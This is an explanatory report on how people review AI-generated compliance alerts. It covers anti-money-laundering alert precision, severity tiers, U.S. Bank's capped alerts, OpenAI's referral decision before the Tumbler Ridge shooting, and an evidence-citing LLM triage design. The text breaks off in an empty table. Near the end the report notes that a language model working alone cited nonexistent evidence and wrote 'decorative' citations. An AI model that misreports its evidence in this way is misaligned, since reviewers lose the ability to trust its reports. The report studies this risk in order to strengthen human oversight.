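# Human review of AI-generated compliance alerts

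## What compliance alerts are and who reviews them

A compliance alert is an automated flag that an event, message, customer or new rule may need action from a firm's compliance staff, who keep the firm within the law and its own policies. A human reviewer then examines the alert and records an outcome, called a disposition. The reviewer may close the alert, escalate it to someone with more time or authority, report it to the state, or make sure the firm acts on it. Much of the published evidence comes from banks, which have very large queues of alerts because anti-money-laundering law requires them to monitor their customers' activity.

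Most alerts concern events inside the firm. Transaction monitoring looks for payment patterns that resemble money laundering. Sanctions screening compares the names on payments and accounts with government lists of people and companies that the firm must not deal with. Surveillance software searches staff emails, chats and calls for signs of market abuse. Other alerts concern the law itself. Software scans what legislatures and regulators publish and flags new rules that may apply to the firm, which compliance staff call horizon scanning. AFME, the trade association for Europe's wholesale banks, and the accountants PwC surveyed 17 firms about AI. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists horizon scanning, money-laundering and customer checks, and monitoring as the main uses of AI in compliance departments.

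For a payment alert, the reviewer decides whether a past payment looks suspicious, and it usually does not. An alert about a new rule requires the reviewer to work out which products, contracts and procedures the rule affects, which takes a legal reading and often involves several departments. Money-laundering alerts are better documented, so this report covers them in detail.

### One alert, from filter to file

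Suppose a customer of a US bank deposits $9,000 in cash four times in two weeks. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting deposits to stay under that threshold, known as structuring, is itself an offence. To catch this, the bank's software flags smaller cash transactions that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. This filter is an example from FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use for the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the main US anti-money-laundering law. The four deposits total $36,000, so the software raises an alert.

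Nobody has judged this customer yet, but the managers' choice of filter already shapes everything that follows. FFIEC expects managers to document their thresholds, test them periodically and generally send changes through the BSA compliance officer or senior management. A system of the kind its manual calls "intelligent" could have flagged the same deposits without a fixed threshold, by comparing them with the account's history or with similar customers.

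Next, somebody has to hand the alert to a reviewer. Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, followed this at a European bank through 23 interviews in 2020 and 2021. The bank ran its transactions through 70 to 100 rules, and the alerts came out in batches. Coordinators, often former investigators, estimated the staff each batch would need and distributed the alerts by type and urgency, so that each investigator got a list and a deadline. (Many firms also sort alerts into severity tiers at this point.)

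The level 1 reviewer makes a quick first check and closes the alert if there is an innocent explanation, for example if the customer owns a restaurant and the deposits match its takings. Otherwise the alert goes to level 2, where a more specialised investigator pulls the account history and customer file, searches the press, and may combine several alerts into one case. EY (2018) surveyed banks in Europe and the Middle East in late 2017 and found that 89% used a generalist level 1 team and 89% passed suspicious cases to a level 2 team. The percentages in EY's charts mostly move in steps of one nineteenth, which suggests that about 19 banks responded and each accounts for about five percentage points. On average, 67% of investigators worked on first reviews of money-laundering alerts and only 22% on the fuller ones.

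A level 2 investigator can usually recommend a report but not decide whether to file one. According to the FFIEC, the findings go to a final decision maker, either one person or a committee, with authority to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. Disagreements typically arise because the business unit knows the customer and sees nothing wrong. Callaway, Kruhm and Castaneda (2021) write in *Who Makes the Final Decision about Filing a SAR?*, published in the American Bankers Association's journal, that the BSA officer's view prevails in such cases. The officer does not have to establish that a crime took place, which is law enforcement's job. The names differ outside the United States, but the pattern is similar. A paper on transaction monitoring published by Swift, the bank-messaging cooperative, describes investigators who discard the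 alert, refer it to a due-diligence team or file a report with the national authority.

Under US rules, a bank has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The period starts once a reviewer has looked into the activity and found it suspicious, not when the software raises the alert. Until then, FFIEC asks only for a "reasonable period of time", so the bank largely sets the pace of level 1 review. Official guidance of October 2025, carried by NCUA (2025), the regulator of US credit unions, encourages banks to document a decision not to file but does not require it, and a short statement will usually do. The file on our restaurant owner may therefore hold a single sentence, and an auditor could not tell from it whether the reviewer looked at the takings or guessed.

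### Precision, and why most alerts are false

Precision is the share of alerts that deserve action. If a firm's software raises 1,000 alerts a day and 50 of them deserve action, its precision is 50 divided by 1,000, or 5%.

That looks like broken software, but it need not be. Suppose the 1,000 alerts come out of 100,000 transactions a day, and that 60 of those transactions really deserve action. The software flags 50 of the 60. It also flags 950 of the 99,940 harmless ones, an error rate of less than 1%. Harmless transactions are so numerous that even this small error rate swamps the queue. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, the base rate here being the 60 in 100,000. In general, with base rate *b*, a share *s* of bad transactions flagged and a share *f* of harmless ones flagged,

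$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

Halving *f* would be technically difficult and would raise the firm's precision only to about 9.5% (50 good alerts against 475 false ones). The software also missed ten bad transactions, which reviewers can't catch because unflagged transactions never reach their queue.

The firm could raise its thresholds until the queue shrank to a comfortable size, but it would then miss more suspicious activity. US examiners watch for this, and FFIEC warns in its examination procedures that banks should not tailor alert volume solely to their existing staff. Accuracy is also a poor measure of reviewers, because someone who closed all 1,000 alerts unread would be right 95% of the time and would miss every case that mattered.

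How realistic is 5%? People in the field often say that 90 to 95% of alerts are false, but the sources cited here all give their figures second-hand. Furst, in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's blog, credits the 90 to 95% figure to a PwC report. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives 95 to 98%, credited to Lannoo and Parlour. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) gives "over 98%", citing a different source. Gerlings and Constantiou give 95 to 98% in one place and over 90% in another, and cite the same paper for both.

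The best count comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a US banking trade group. Nineteen of its member banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, about 4% of the number of alerts. This figure only approximates precision, since one report can cover several alerts and some reports begin with an employee's tip rather than an alert. But it is based on millions of alerts, and it suggests that the invented firm's 5% is about right.

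EY's survey is much smaller, but it breaks the outcomes down by line of business:

| What became of the alert | Retail | Corporate | Wealth | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended in a SAR | 14.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Worth investigating, no report | 9.1% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 6.2% |
| Raised through a data error | 1.1% | 15.0% | 0.3% | 9.0% |
| Went no further than first review | 75.7% | 69.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% |

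If "false" means that no report followed, the false share runs from 86% in retail banking to 99.8% in markets. If it means that the alert was not even worth investigating, the range is 77% to 94%. The popular figure is therefore roughly right for large banks' money-laundering alerts around 2017, but it should not be treated as a constant. It also uses the word "false" loosely. An alert that ends without a report is one that a reviewer judged unsuspicious, perhaps in a hurry, and banks rarely learn how even their filed reports turned out. The figure does not apply to other queues either. In sanctions screening, the Bank Policy Institute's members reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or four in ten million. None of these counts covers staff messages or new rules.

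### Four jobs for AI

A firm that says it uses AI on its alerts may mean that the AI raises the alert, ranks it, drafts the reasoning, or recommends (or even carries out) the disposition. The work left for the human reviewer is quite different in each case.

An AI that raises alerts replaces or supplements the fixed rules. The reviewer still has to decide whether the activity is suspicious, but may first have to work out why the software flagged it. For a rule-based alert, the reason is the threshold that was crossed, but someone has to explain an alert from a model that weighs many variables at once.

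Ranking leaves the rules in place but changes the order in which people review alerts. At the bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied, a model scored alerts from the simpler rules from 1 to 100, and in one of two trials the coordinators used the scores to send out the riskiest alerts first. A person still examined every alert, but the investigators could see the score before forming their own opinion, which the researchers treat as a possible source of bias.

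Using AI to draft reports is newer. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a set of AI agents that assemble the risk indicators and transaction details, write the narrative section of a suspicious activity report and attach confidence scores to its parts. Another agent checks the text against regulatory requirements, and an investigator then reviews and refines the draft. Writing the narrative used to force investigators to go through the transactions. Editing a draft saves typing, but it also lets them produce a polished report without opening those transactions.

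A system that recommends a disposition goes further by giving the reviewer an answer to accept or reject. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes a system built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that includes cited evidence and a statement of uncertainty with each recommendation. Under this proposal, investigators remain accountable for the outcome, though that accountability means little if they don't open the evidence.

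When the software closes an alert itself, nobody reviews the alert first. In the European bank's other trial, the system used the same scores to close the lowest-scoring alerts, and a dedicated team evaluated those closures afterwards. The investigators' workload fell by about 20%. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization* reports a larger effect on real bank data, with 80% fewer false alerts while the system kept over 90% of the true ones. At the invented firm, such a filter would cut the 950 false alerts to 190 and keep at least 45 of the 50 true ones. The queue would shrink to about 235 and precision would rise to 19%, but up to five cases a day that deserved action would be removed before anyone read them.

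Vendors give different accounts of how much alert review banks have handed to AI. WorkFusion's *Making False Positives Irrelevant* (2026) advertises AI agents that review every alert and decide, in place of a level 1 analyst, whether to close it or pass it on. The company counts 10 of the 20 largest US banks as having embraced AI-based decisions in financial-crime work. Moody's *Managing team size to include AI Coworkers* describes a more cautious practice, in which AI retrieves documents and drafts text while staff make the decisions on suspicion, escalation and reporting. Both companies have a commercial interest in their accounts, and each account may be true of some banks.

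The more of the work the machine does, the greater the scope for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. Low precision leads to alert fatigue, where reviewers pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that were false or trivial. Either can lead to rubber-stamping, where the reviewer approves a recommendation without a check that could have changed the decision.

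### How many firms use it

Two surveys from 2026, both backed by companies that sell compliance software, give an idea of adoption. Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026), produced with its sponsor konaAI, covered 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders, about 30% of them in financial services. About 83% said their organisations used AI, and nearly 40% had deployed it for risk assessment and monitoring. Compliance teams lagged behind their employers. About 30% did not use AI yet, and nearly 27% had used it for less than six months. Only about a quarter of respondents reported strong governance of AI, and 42% said they trusted its outputs.

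Wolters Kluwer's *Q1 2026 banking compliance AI trend report* (2026) covers 148 financial institutions. Of these, 31.8% had AI or machine learning in production, 29.1% were running pilots, and 12.2% called their strategy well defined and resourced. These figures are well below the other survey's 83%, but the gap means little because the two surveys used different questions and covered different kinds of firm.

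Neither headline figure separates the four jobs. A company counts as a user of AI whether its compliance officer summarises documents with a chatbot or its software closes hundreds of alerts a day. Interest in automatic closure is older than these chatbots. In EY's 2017 survey, 74% of respondents were investing, or planning to invest, in analytics that would score alerts or close them automatically.

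## How severity levels are set and what they decide

Many firms assign each alert a severity level before anyone reads it, usually a single word such as high, medium or low. The level determines how soon someone reviews the alert and how much work they put into it. It often stands for several different things at once, which causes much of the trouble with severity levels.

### Four quantities behind one label

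A "high" label may mean that a breach would be serious, that a breach is likely, that someone has to act soon, or that the model gave its estimate a high confidence score.

Suppose two alerts reach the invented firm on the same morning. One is about a new rule, which the firm has a 2% chance of breaking at a cost of $1,000,000. The other is about a payment, with a 30% chance of a breach that would cost $20,000. Anyone who ranks by likelihood will start with the payment. Expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, gives the opposite order:

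$$0.02 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 20{,}000 \qquad\qquad 0.30 \times 20{,}000 = 6{,}000$$

The expected loss from the new rule is more than three times that from the older one, but a firm that combines likelihood and harm into a single grade may not notice. A serious but unlikely violation and a likely but less serious one both get the grade "medium", so the reviewer can't tell them apart by their labels.

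Urgency can change the order again. If the rule takes effect in nine months and the payment goes out this afternoon, the reviewer should handle the payment first, because the rule can wait a day without harm. The rule should still get more work when the reviewer turns to it.

Confidence in an estimate is easily confused with the likelihood being estimated. The 2% might be based on thousands of similar cases or only a handful. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%, the rule's expected loss could range from $5,000 to $80,000, and at the low end it would be lower than the payment's. Low confidence is a reason to find out more, but a firm that treats it as low severity gives those alerts the least attention.

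Model scores can be confusing because they look like probabilities. A score of 80 out of 100 means an 80% chance that an alert deserves action only if about 80 in every 100 alerts with that score turn out to deserve it. Statisticians call this calibration, and a firm has to check it against past outcomes.

The system proposed in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* has separate output fields for the recommended disposition (dismiss, monitor or escalate), the confidence in that recommendation and the next steps. It has no separate field for the size of the possible harm or for a deadline, so a firm that wanted to rank alerts by expected harm would have to add them.

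Expected harm is also an incomplete basis for setting severity levels. Someone has to put a number on the harm from each breach, and for a threat of violence that number is close to a guess. The calculation can also treat a small chance of ruin as equal to frequent minor losses, which few boards would accept.

### Choosing the cut-offs

Once a firm has chosen what to rank alerts by, it has to decide where one tier ends and the next begins. The simplest method is a written rule, such as rating every possible sanctions match as high severity. Staff and examiners can predict which tier such a rule will assign. But it puts a match on only a common surname in the same tier as a match on full name, birth date and passport number.

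A model score allows finer distinctions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a new tool for detecting abusive images in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The tool gives each image a risk score, which helps reviewers decide what to examine first. According to Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, OpenAI's early internal tests found that the tool could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones as the existing system. Flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse, since roughly the same number of abusive images came from 52% as many flagged images. The tests compared the tool only with OpenAI's own earlier system, so they don't measure how many abusive images both systems miss.

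A firm can also draw the line where a review stops paying for itself. Let *p* be the chance that an alert deserves action, *c* the chance that a reviewer would spot this, *L* the loss that spotting it would prevent, and *k* the cost of the review. The review is worth doing when

$$p \times c \times L > k$$

In practice, the number of staff often determines the severity cut-off for review. If reviewers can read 400 alerts a day, they read the 400 most severe. This is a sensible way to handle a busy day, but as a permanent policy it ties the cut-off to past hiring budgets, and the firm would still read only 400 alerts a day if the risk doubled.

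### What each tier gets

Here is how the invented firm's 1,000 daily alerts divide:

| Tier | Alerts a day | Deserve action | Precision | Alerts read per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 30 | 30% | about 3 |
| Medium | 300 | 15 | 5% | 20 |
| Low | 600 | 5 | 0.8% | 120 |

The severity level determines who reviews the alert, by when, how deeply, and whether one person's decision is enough. A high-severity alert might go to a senior reviewer the same day, with the full account history and customer file. A low-severity alert might wait a week for a junior reviewer, who reads only the alert and writes a one-line note. The time allowed for the review usually differs too. Some firms require a second signature on important decisions. This helps most when a reviewer closes a high-severity alert, because a closed alert, unlike an escalated one, probably won't be reviewed again.

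Managers who see a table like this will be tempted to close low-tier alerts without review. Doing so avoids 600 of the 1,000 reviews, or 60%, but misses five of the 50 real cases, or 10%. It saves less than 60% of the working time if reviewers were already spending the least time on each low alert.

Whether the low tier should go unreviewed depends on how much its five real cases would cost the firm. Suppose a review costs $20, a reviewer spots 80% of real cases, and each one spotted saves $20,000. Each review in the low tier then prevents an average loss of about $133, so skipping these reviews would lose more money than it saves. If each case spotted saves only $2,000, the average falls to about $13, which is less than the cost of a review. If the firm sorted its alerts by likelihood alone, an unlikely $1,000,000 breach would also end up in the low tier, and it would cost more than all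 45 real cases in the other two tiers at $20,000 each.

Tiers also drift over time. Staff who set or adjust the levels have a reason to push them up, because a "low" rating can look terrible a year later and nobody gets into trouble for a "high" one. Suppose they move 200 typical medium alerts into the high tier. It now holds 300 alerts, of which 40 deserve action, so its precision has fallen from 30% to about 13%. If the senior reviewers still have time for only 100 alerts a day and pick them at random, they will find about 13 real cases instead of 30. Tight deadlines can create the opposite pressure, because downgrading an alert is an easy way to avoid being late with it.

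The label may also influence the reviewer. Gerlings and Constantiou had the same worry about risk scores. A reviewer who opens an alert labeled low expects to find nothing and is right 119 times out of 120, so they can miss the exception without being very careless. If reviewers overlook two of the five real cases, the firm's records show three in 600, the tier looks safer than it is, and a model trained on those records will score similar alerts even lower. A firm could test whether the label has this effect by hiding it on a random portion of alerts and comparing how often reviewers escalate alerts with and without it.

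### Testing below the cut-off

Each day, the hypothetical firm's software misses ten bad transactions among 99,000 unflagged ones, so a tester sampling at random would have to read about 9,900 to find one.

Compliance teams therefore usually check activity just below the threshold. For the $30,000 cash filter, a tester could select the customers whose total was between $25,000 and $30,000 and have investigators treat them as if the software had flagged them. If these customers turn out to be suspicious about as often as those just above $30,000, the threshold isn't separating suspicious customers from the rest, and the firm should lower it. If almost none are suspicious, the firm can keep the threshold or perhaps raise it. The result doesn't apply to customers far below the threshold, where suspicious activity is presumably rarer, and the test can't find kinds of laundering the firm has no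 rule for.

### U.S. Bank's capped alerts

U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, ran such tests for years and disliked the results. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how, from at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank set its monitoring software to produce a certain number of alerts each month. The bank ran 22 queries for suspicious patterns and capped the six that produced the most alerts. An employee's internal notes recorded that the number of alerts worked depended increasingly on staffing levels alone. As late as 2012, the bank had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators.

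From 2007 the bank had investigators examine samples of transactions that fell just below its thresholds. In November 2011 its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* gives a range of more than 25% and up to 80%, which is compatible with that average. These rates are far above those of banks generally, which file about one report for every 25 alerts. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012.

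Other settings also suppressed alerts. Once an account had triggered an alert, the same queries could not trigger another for 90 days, even if the activity looked highly suspicious or the first alert had ended in a report. A customer splitting cash deposits could have continued for three months without a second alert. A limited 2013 review of three queries concluded that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The bank also let people who were not its customers send money through a large money transmitter at its branches. It kept those transfers out of the monitoring software, so testing below the cut-off could not have found them.

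The people in charge knew about the problem. In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer in a memo that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator could argue that they should be reviewing more alerts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal supervisor, repeatedly warned the bank not to limit its monitoring to fit its resources. Bank officials hid the caps from the OCC. In 2013 employees listed the caps as a weakness in a presentation prepared for the chief executive, but the chief compliance officer removed the references.

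The U.S. Attorney's Office says that when the bank later reviewed six months of activity, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts. That rate is far below the 50% found just under the limits, as one would expect from a search that reached further down. But the alerts the caps had suppressed were still more than twice as likely to lead to a report as those large banks normally read, where the usual rate is one in 25.

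The bank's parent company accepted responsibility, agreed to the prosecutors' statement of facts and paid $528 million. In return, prosecutors deferred two criminal charges for two years. The agencies' penalties overlap. The Federal Reserve (2018) lists $185 million from FinCEN, for example, but FinCEN collected only $70 million of that separately and counted the rest as covered by payments under the Justice Department's actions. The law firm Paul, Weiss puts the combined total at $613 million. In March 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Paul, Weiss calls it FinCEN's first penalty on a bank compliance officer for failures of this kind.

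In 2011 a U.S. Bank investigator looked into Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal payday-lending business, and told supervisors that he was hiding behind shell companies. The bank closed some of his accounts but left others open and opened new ones, which took in over $176 million more from the business. It didn't report him until November 2013, after prosecutors served it with a subpoena. The caps played no part in this episode, since the alert had reached an investigator who understood it. The bank failed when deciding whether to tell anyone outside, a decision that has its own cut-off.

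### The ChatGPT account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI faced the same kind of decision in June 2025, but the case involved a breach of its own usage policy, and the company had no duty to report suspicions as banks do. It banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account without telling the police. Nearly eight months later, on 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, attacked people at home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Police say she killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

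The firmest explanation of what happened comes from OpenAI. O’Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the user's account and human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the account to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account for a policy violation but did not refer it, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) adds that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral.

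It is less certain what the chats contained and who wanted to contact the police. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes the flagged material as discussions of scenarios involving gun violence. According to the law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. In a lawsuit filed in California in September 2026, British Columbia alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, which the leadership refused. OpenAI had not yet responded to the complaint when Tom's Hardware covered it, and no court has tested the claim.

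Edelson quotes the threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A case had to be both likely enough to be "credible" and urgent enough to be "imminent". The harm also had to be serious, but greater harm did not lower the other requirements, so a possible massacre had to look as imminent as a possible assault. Ranking cases by expected harm would have treated the two very differently. A user who keeps describing shootings but never mentions a date is unlikely to meet a test of imminence, though many people would want somebody to check on that user.

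There is a real case for a strict threshold, though. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and many write about violence because they are novelists, are frightened, or are reading the news. If one in a thousand flagged accounts (an invented figure) belonged to a future attacker, referring them all would send the police after 999 harmless people for each attacker. Knowing how this case ended also makes the June 2025 decision look easier than it was.

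The ban did little to reduce the danger. It ended her use of that account, but after the attack OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account that its system for detecting returning offenders had missed.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary writes that a case may now qualify even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She also writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She dates the work with experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so it probably began before the attack. She does not say whether OpenAI rechecked accounts that staff had banned under the stricter criteria. A new cut-off applies only to new alerts unless somebody reopens the old ones, as U.S. Bank eventually had to do.

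She also promised the Canadian government a direct contact for its police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that April, describes the resulting process. Trained staff assess each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, give it low priority, act on a violation or escalate it. A small subset receives an in-depth investigation with structured criteria. The test for telling the police is still an "imminent and credible risk", so OpenAI has changed the evidence it accepts more than the wording of the test.

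*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes further measures that OpenAI announced in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. These steps give staff options for dealing with a worrying user short of a permanent ban or a call to the police. OpenAI also disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year and promised a first Community Safety Report for early 2027. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for that number. Unless OpenAI publishes how many accounts its staff reviewed and what the police found, outsiders cannot tell whether the looser criteria are identifying dangerous people or mostly sending officers to harmless ones.

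## What an impact assessment must show the reviewer

The severity level determines how soon a reviewer opens an alert. The reviewer then reads the impact assessment, which covers what the alert affects, how badly, what the evidence is, and what the firm should do. A reviewer who can't check the assessment must either believe it or redo the work. Some firms now use a language model to write it, so the reviewer also needs a way to spot mistakes in well-written text.

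### For a new rule

ServiceNow's *Impact assessments for the regulatory alerts* (2025), a page from the software company's manual, describes one way to divide the work. A regulatory change manager interprets the change and identifies the policies, controls and legal requirements it affects. The employee who handles the alert then asks an expert in that area of regulation for an impact assessment. The expert either makes a risk assessment, concentrating on the parts of the firm the change is most likely to affect, or answers a questionnaire. Firms can write a questionnaire for a particular law, such as the EU's AI Act. A questionnaire makes experts' answers easier to compare, but it won't cover consequences its writer didn't foresee.

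Wolters Kluwer's *Why regulatory change management programs stall* (2026) covers the later steps, in which a bank maps the change to its products and legal entities, assigns each task an owner and a deadline, and keeps proof of completion. The company, which sells software for this, gives no source for its claim that such programmes cut "regulatory lag risk", the risk from responding late to a new rule, by 40 to 60%.

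Suppose a new rule takes effect in nine months and requires the invented firm to recheck its customers' identity documents every two years instead of every three. The expert has to answer four questions:

1. Does the rule apply? It covers personal accounts, and the firm has 60,000 customers with one.
2. What does it affect? It affects the written policy on identity checks, the software that schedules them and the teams that carry them out.
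3. What is the gap? The firm makes 20,000 checks a year and will need 30,000. Another 20,000 customers will already be overdue on the day the rule takes effect, because their last check was more than two years earlier.
4. Who must act, and by when? The head of customer checks has nine months to clear those 20,000 on top of the usual work, and probably needs more staff.

An expert who wrote only "update the identity-check policy" would be correct, but the firm would still break the rule 20,000 times on the first day. A reviewer could spot the omission only if the assessment gave the number of customers and the dates of their last checks. Reviewers should check an answer of "does not apply" especially carefully, because it ends the process and nobody will look for a gap afterwards. The answer should include the clause that exempts the firm.

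### For a suspicious payment

An assessment of a payment alert has to cover the trigger, the customer's history, any linked accounts and the innocent explanation. The trigger should include the threshold or score and the transactions behind it, so the reviewer can check whether the software counted correctly. The reviewer needs the history to judge what is normal for this customer, since $36,000 in cash over a fortnight may be ordinary for one restaurant and far too much for another. Linked accounts matter because launderers spread money among several people, each of whom may look harmless alone.

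About 95% of alerts deserve no action, so an innocent explanation settles most of them. That explanation needs evidence as much as a suspicion does. Owning a restaurant makes a customer's cash deposits plausible, but it doesn't show that the cash came from diners.

### A design that has to cite its evidence

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* describes how software could write such an assessment. The system first collects evidence by selecting records that match the customer, period and alert type, removing any that the investigator is not allowed to see, and ranking the rest by relevance. This produces a small set of items, each with an identifier, that includes the bank's policies, the customer's profile, what triggered the alert, the transactions and similar past cases.

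A language model then drafts the assessment from this bundle. It must recommend a disposition, cite at least one item by its identifier in every paragraph, and list the evidence that supports its recommendation separately from evidence that contradicts it or is missing. Separating the evidence is sensible because the model could otherwise write fluently about the restaurant without mentioning that nobody has seen its till records.

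Next, a separate program checks that every cited item exists and that the amounts and dates in the draft match the evidence. If either check fails, the program sends the draft back to the model with a specific correction.

A citation can pass this check and still have had no influence on the recommendation. The researchers call such citations "decorative" and look for them with counterfactual checks, in which the system makes a small change to the facts and records how the model responds. For example, the system can remove a pattern of split deposits that the model cited as a reason, and test whether the recommendation changes. It can also delete a cited item from the bundle and test whether the model stops citing it and adjusts its reasoning. The finished assessment lists a few changes to the facts that would have reversed the recommendation, which helps the investigator decide what to look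 for next.

The researchers tested the design on synthetic data. Their main dataset has 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions, generated from a statistical model of a real bank's confidential records. They added cases from a money-laundering simulator. They trained the systems on the earliest 70% of alerts and tested them on the latest 20%. In the table, recall is the share of suspicious alerts that the system escalated, and precision is the share of escalated alerts that were suspicious.

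| System | Precision | Recall | Sentences that their citations support | Errors in amounts or dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% | – | – |
| Machine learning on account statistics | 42% | 66% | – | – |
| Machine learning on the payment network | 46% | 71% | – | – |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 54% | 11% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% | 83% | 6% |
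| The same with counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 88% | 3% |

Most of the improvement came from retrieving evidence. On its own, the language model did worse than ordinary machine learning, and 38% of the items it cited did not exist. The counterfactual checks improved accuracy only slightly, but they raised the score on the deletion test from 57% to 76%.

The remaining errors would still matter to a reviewer. If 12% of sentences lack support, a ten-sentence rationale contains an average of 1.2 unsupported sentences. The measure of support is also lenient, because a sentence counts as supported if the cited item contains the same names and figures, even if the item doesn't justify the conclusion. If the 75% recall carried over to the invented firm, 12 or 13 of its 50 real cases a day would reach the reviewer with a recommendation to dismiss or only monitor them.

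The experiment included no human reviewers, so it does not show whether they would catch those cases. The researchers also created the policy documents and case notes themselves and don't name the language model, so it is hard to predict how well the design would work on a bank's real, untidy files.

### One alert, written twice

Here is how a system might summarise the restaurant owner's alert (the details are invented):

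> Low risk. The customer owns a restaurant, and cash deposits are normal for this type of business. No earlier alerts. Recommendation: close. Confidence: 94%. **[Approve]**

And here is the same alert as a record that the reviewer can check. The codes in brackets link to the documents.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Four cash deposits of $9,000 on 2, 5, 9 and 13 March, total $36,000. The filter's limit is $30,000 in 15 days. (T1–T4) |
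| Customer history | Restaurant, customer for six years, no earlier alerts. Usual cash deposits are about $15,000 a fortnight, in uneven amounts. (K1, T5) |
| Linked accounts | On 14 March the restaurant sent $20,000 to a company that the same owner set up in January. (T6) |
| Supports closing | Restaurants often take cash. (P1) |
| Contradicts closing | Cash deposits more than doubled while card takings stayed flat. (T7) All four deposits fall just below the $10,000 reporting threshold. |
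| Missing | Till records for March; the owner's explanation for the payment to the new company. |
| Would reverse the recommendation | Till records showing cash takings well below $36,000. |
| Recommendation | Close. Confidence: 94%. |

The recommendation to close the alert looks wrong in the record, even though nothing in the summary is false and the recommendation has the same confidence in both versions.

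With only the summary, the reviewer can approve the recommendation or reject it on a hunch; to do better, they must open the account and redo the assessment. With the record, they can escalate the alert because cash doubled while card sales did not, hold it until the till records arrive, or ask a colleague to look into the new company. They can also open T7 and find that the system misread the card takings. If they still close the alert, they can write down which evidence persuaded them, so that an auditor can judge whether that was reasonable.

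The record takes more computation to produce and more time to read. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* suggests reducing computation by running the full process only on the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts. Alerts that the software confidently classifies as harmless would then have the least detailed records, so an error like the one above would probably go unnoticed.

### Fraud analysts and explanations

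Experiments give only partial support for the idea that reviewers decide better when the software explains itself. One difficulty is that "explanation" covers different things. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes between helping people consider the evidence for themselves and helping them understand the system and its reliability. The two best experiments on professional reviewers tested explanations of the system.

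In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) recruited three professional fraud analysts to review an online retailer's payments, drawn from the range of risk scores in which the retailer's model was least certain. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation of the score. The explanation showed the six facts that had contributed most to the score, coloured red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. Three standard methods, LIME, TreeInterpreter and SHAP, generated the explanations. The analysts reviewed 200 payments in each of the first two stages and 300 with each type of explanation.

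Half of the payments in this test were fraudulent, far more than the analysts normally see. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the same analysts and the real fraud rate of 15% (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022). They used 500 payments per condition and let the analysts escalate a payment as well as accept or reject it. They also added two kinds of sham explanation, one that listed facts at random and one that listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

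| What the analysts saw | Jesus and colleagues: accuracy | Seconds per decision | Amarasinghe and colleagues: accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
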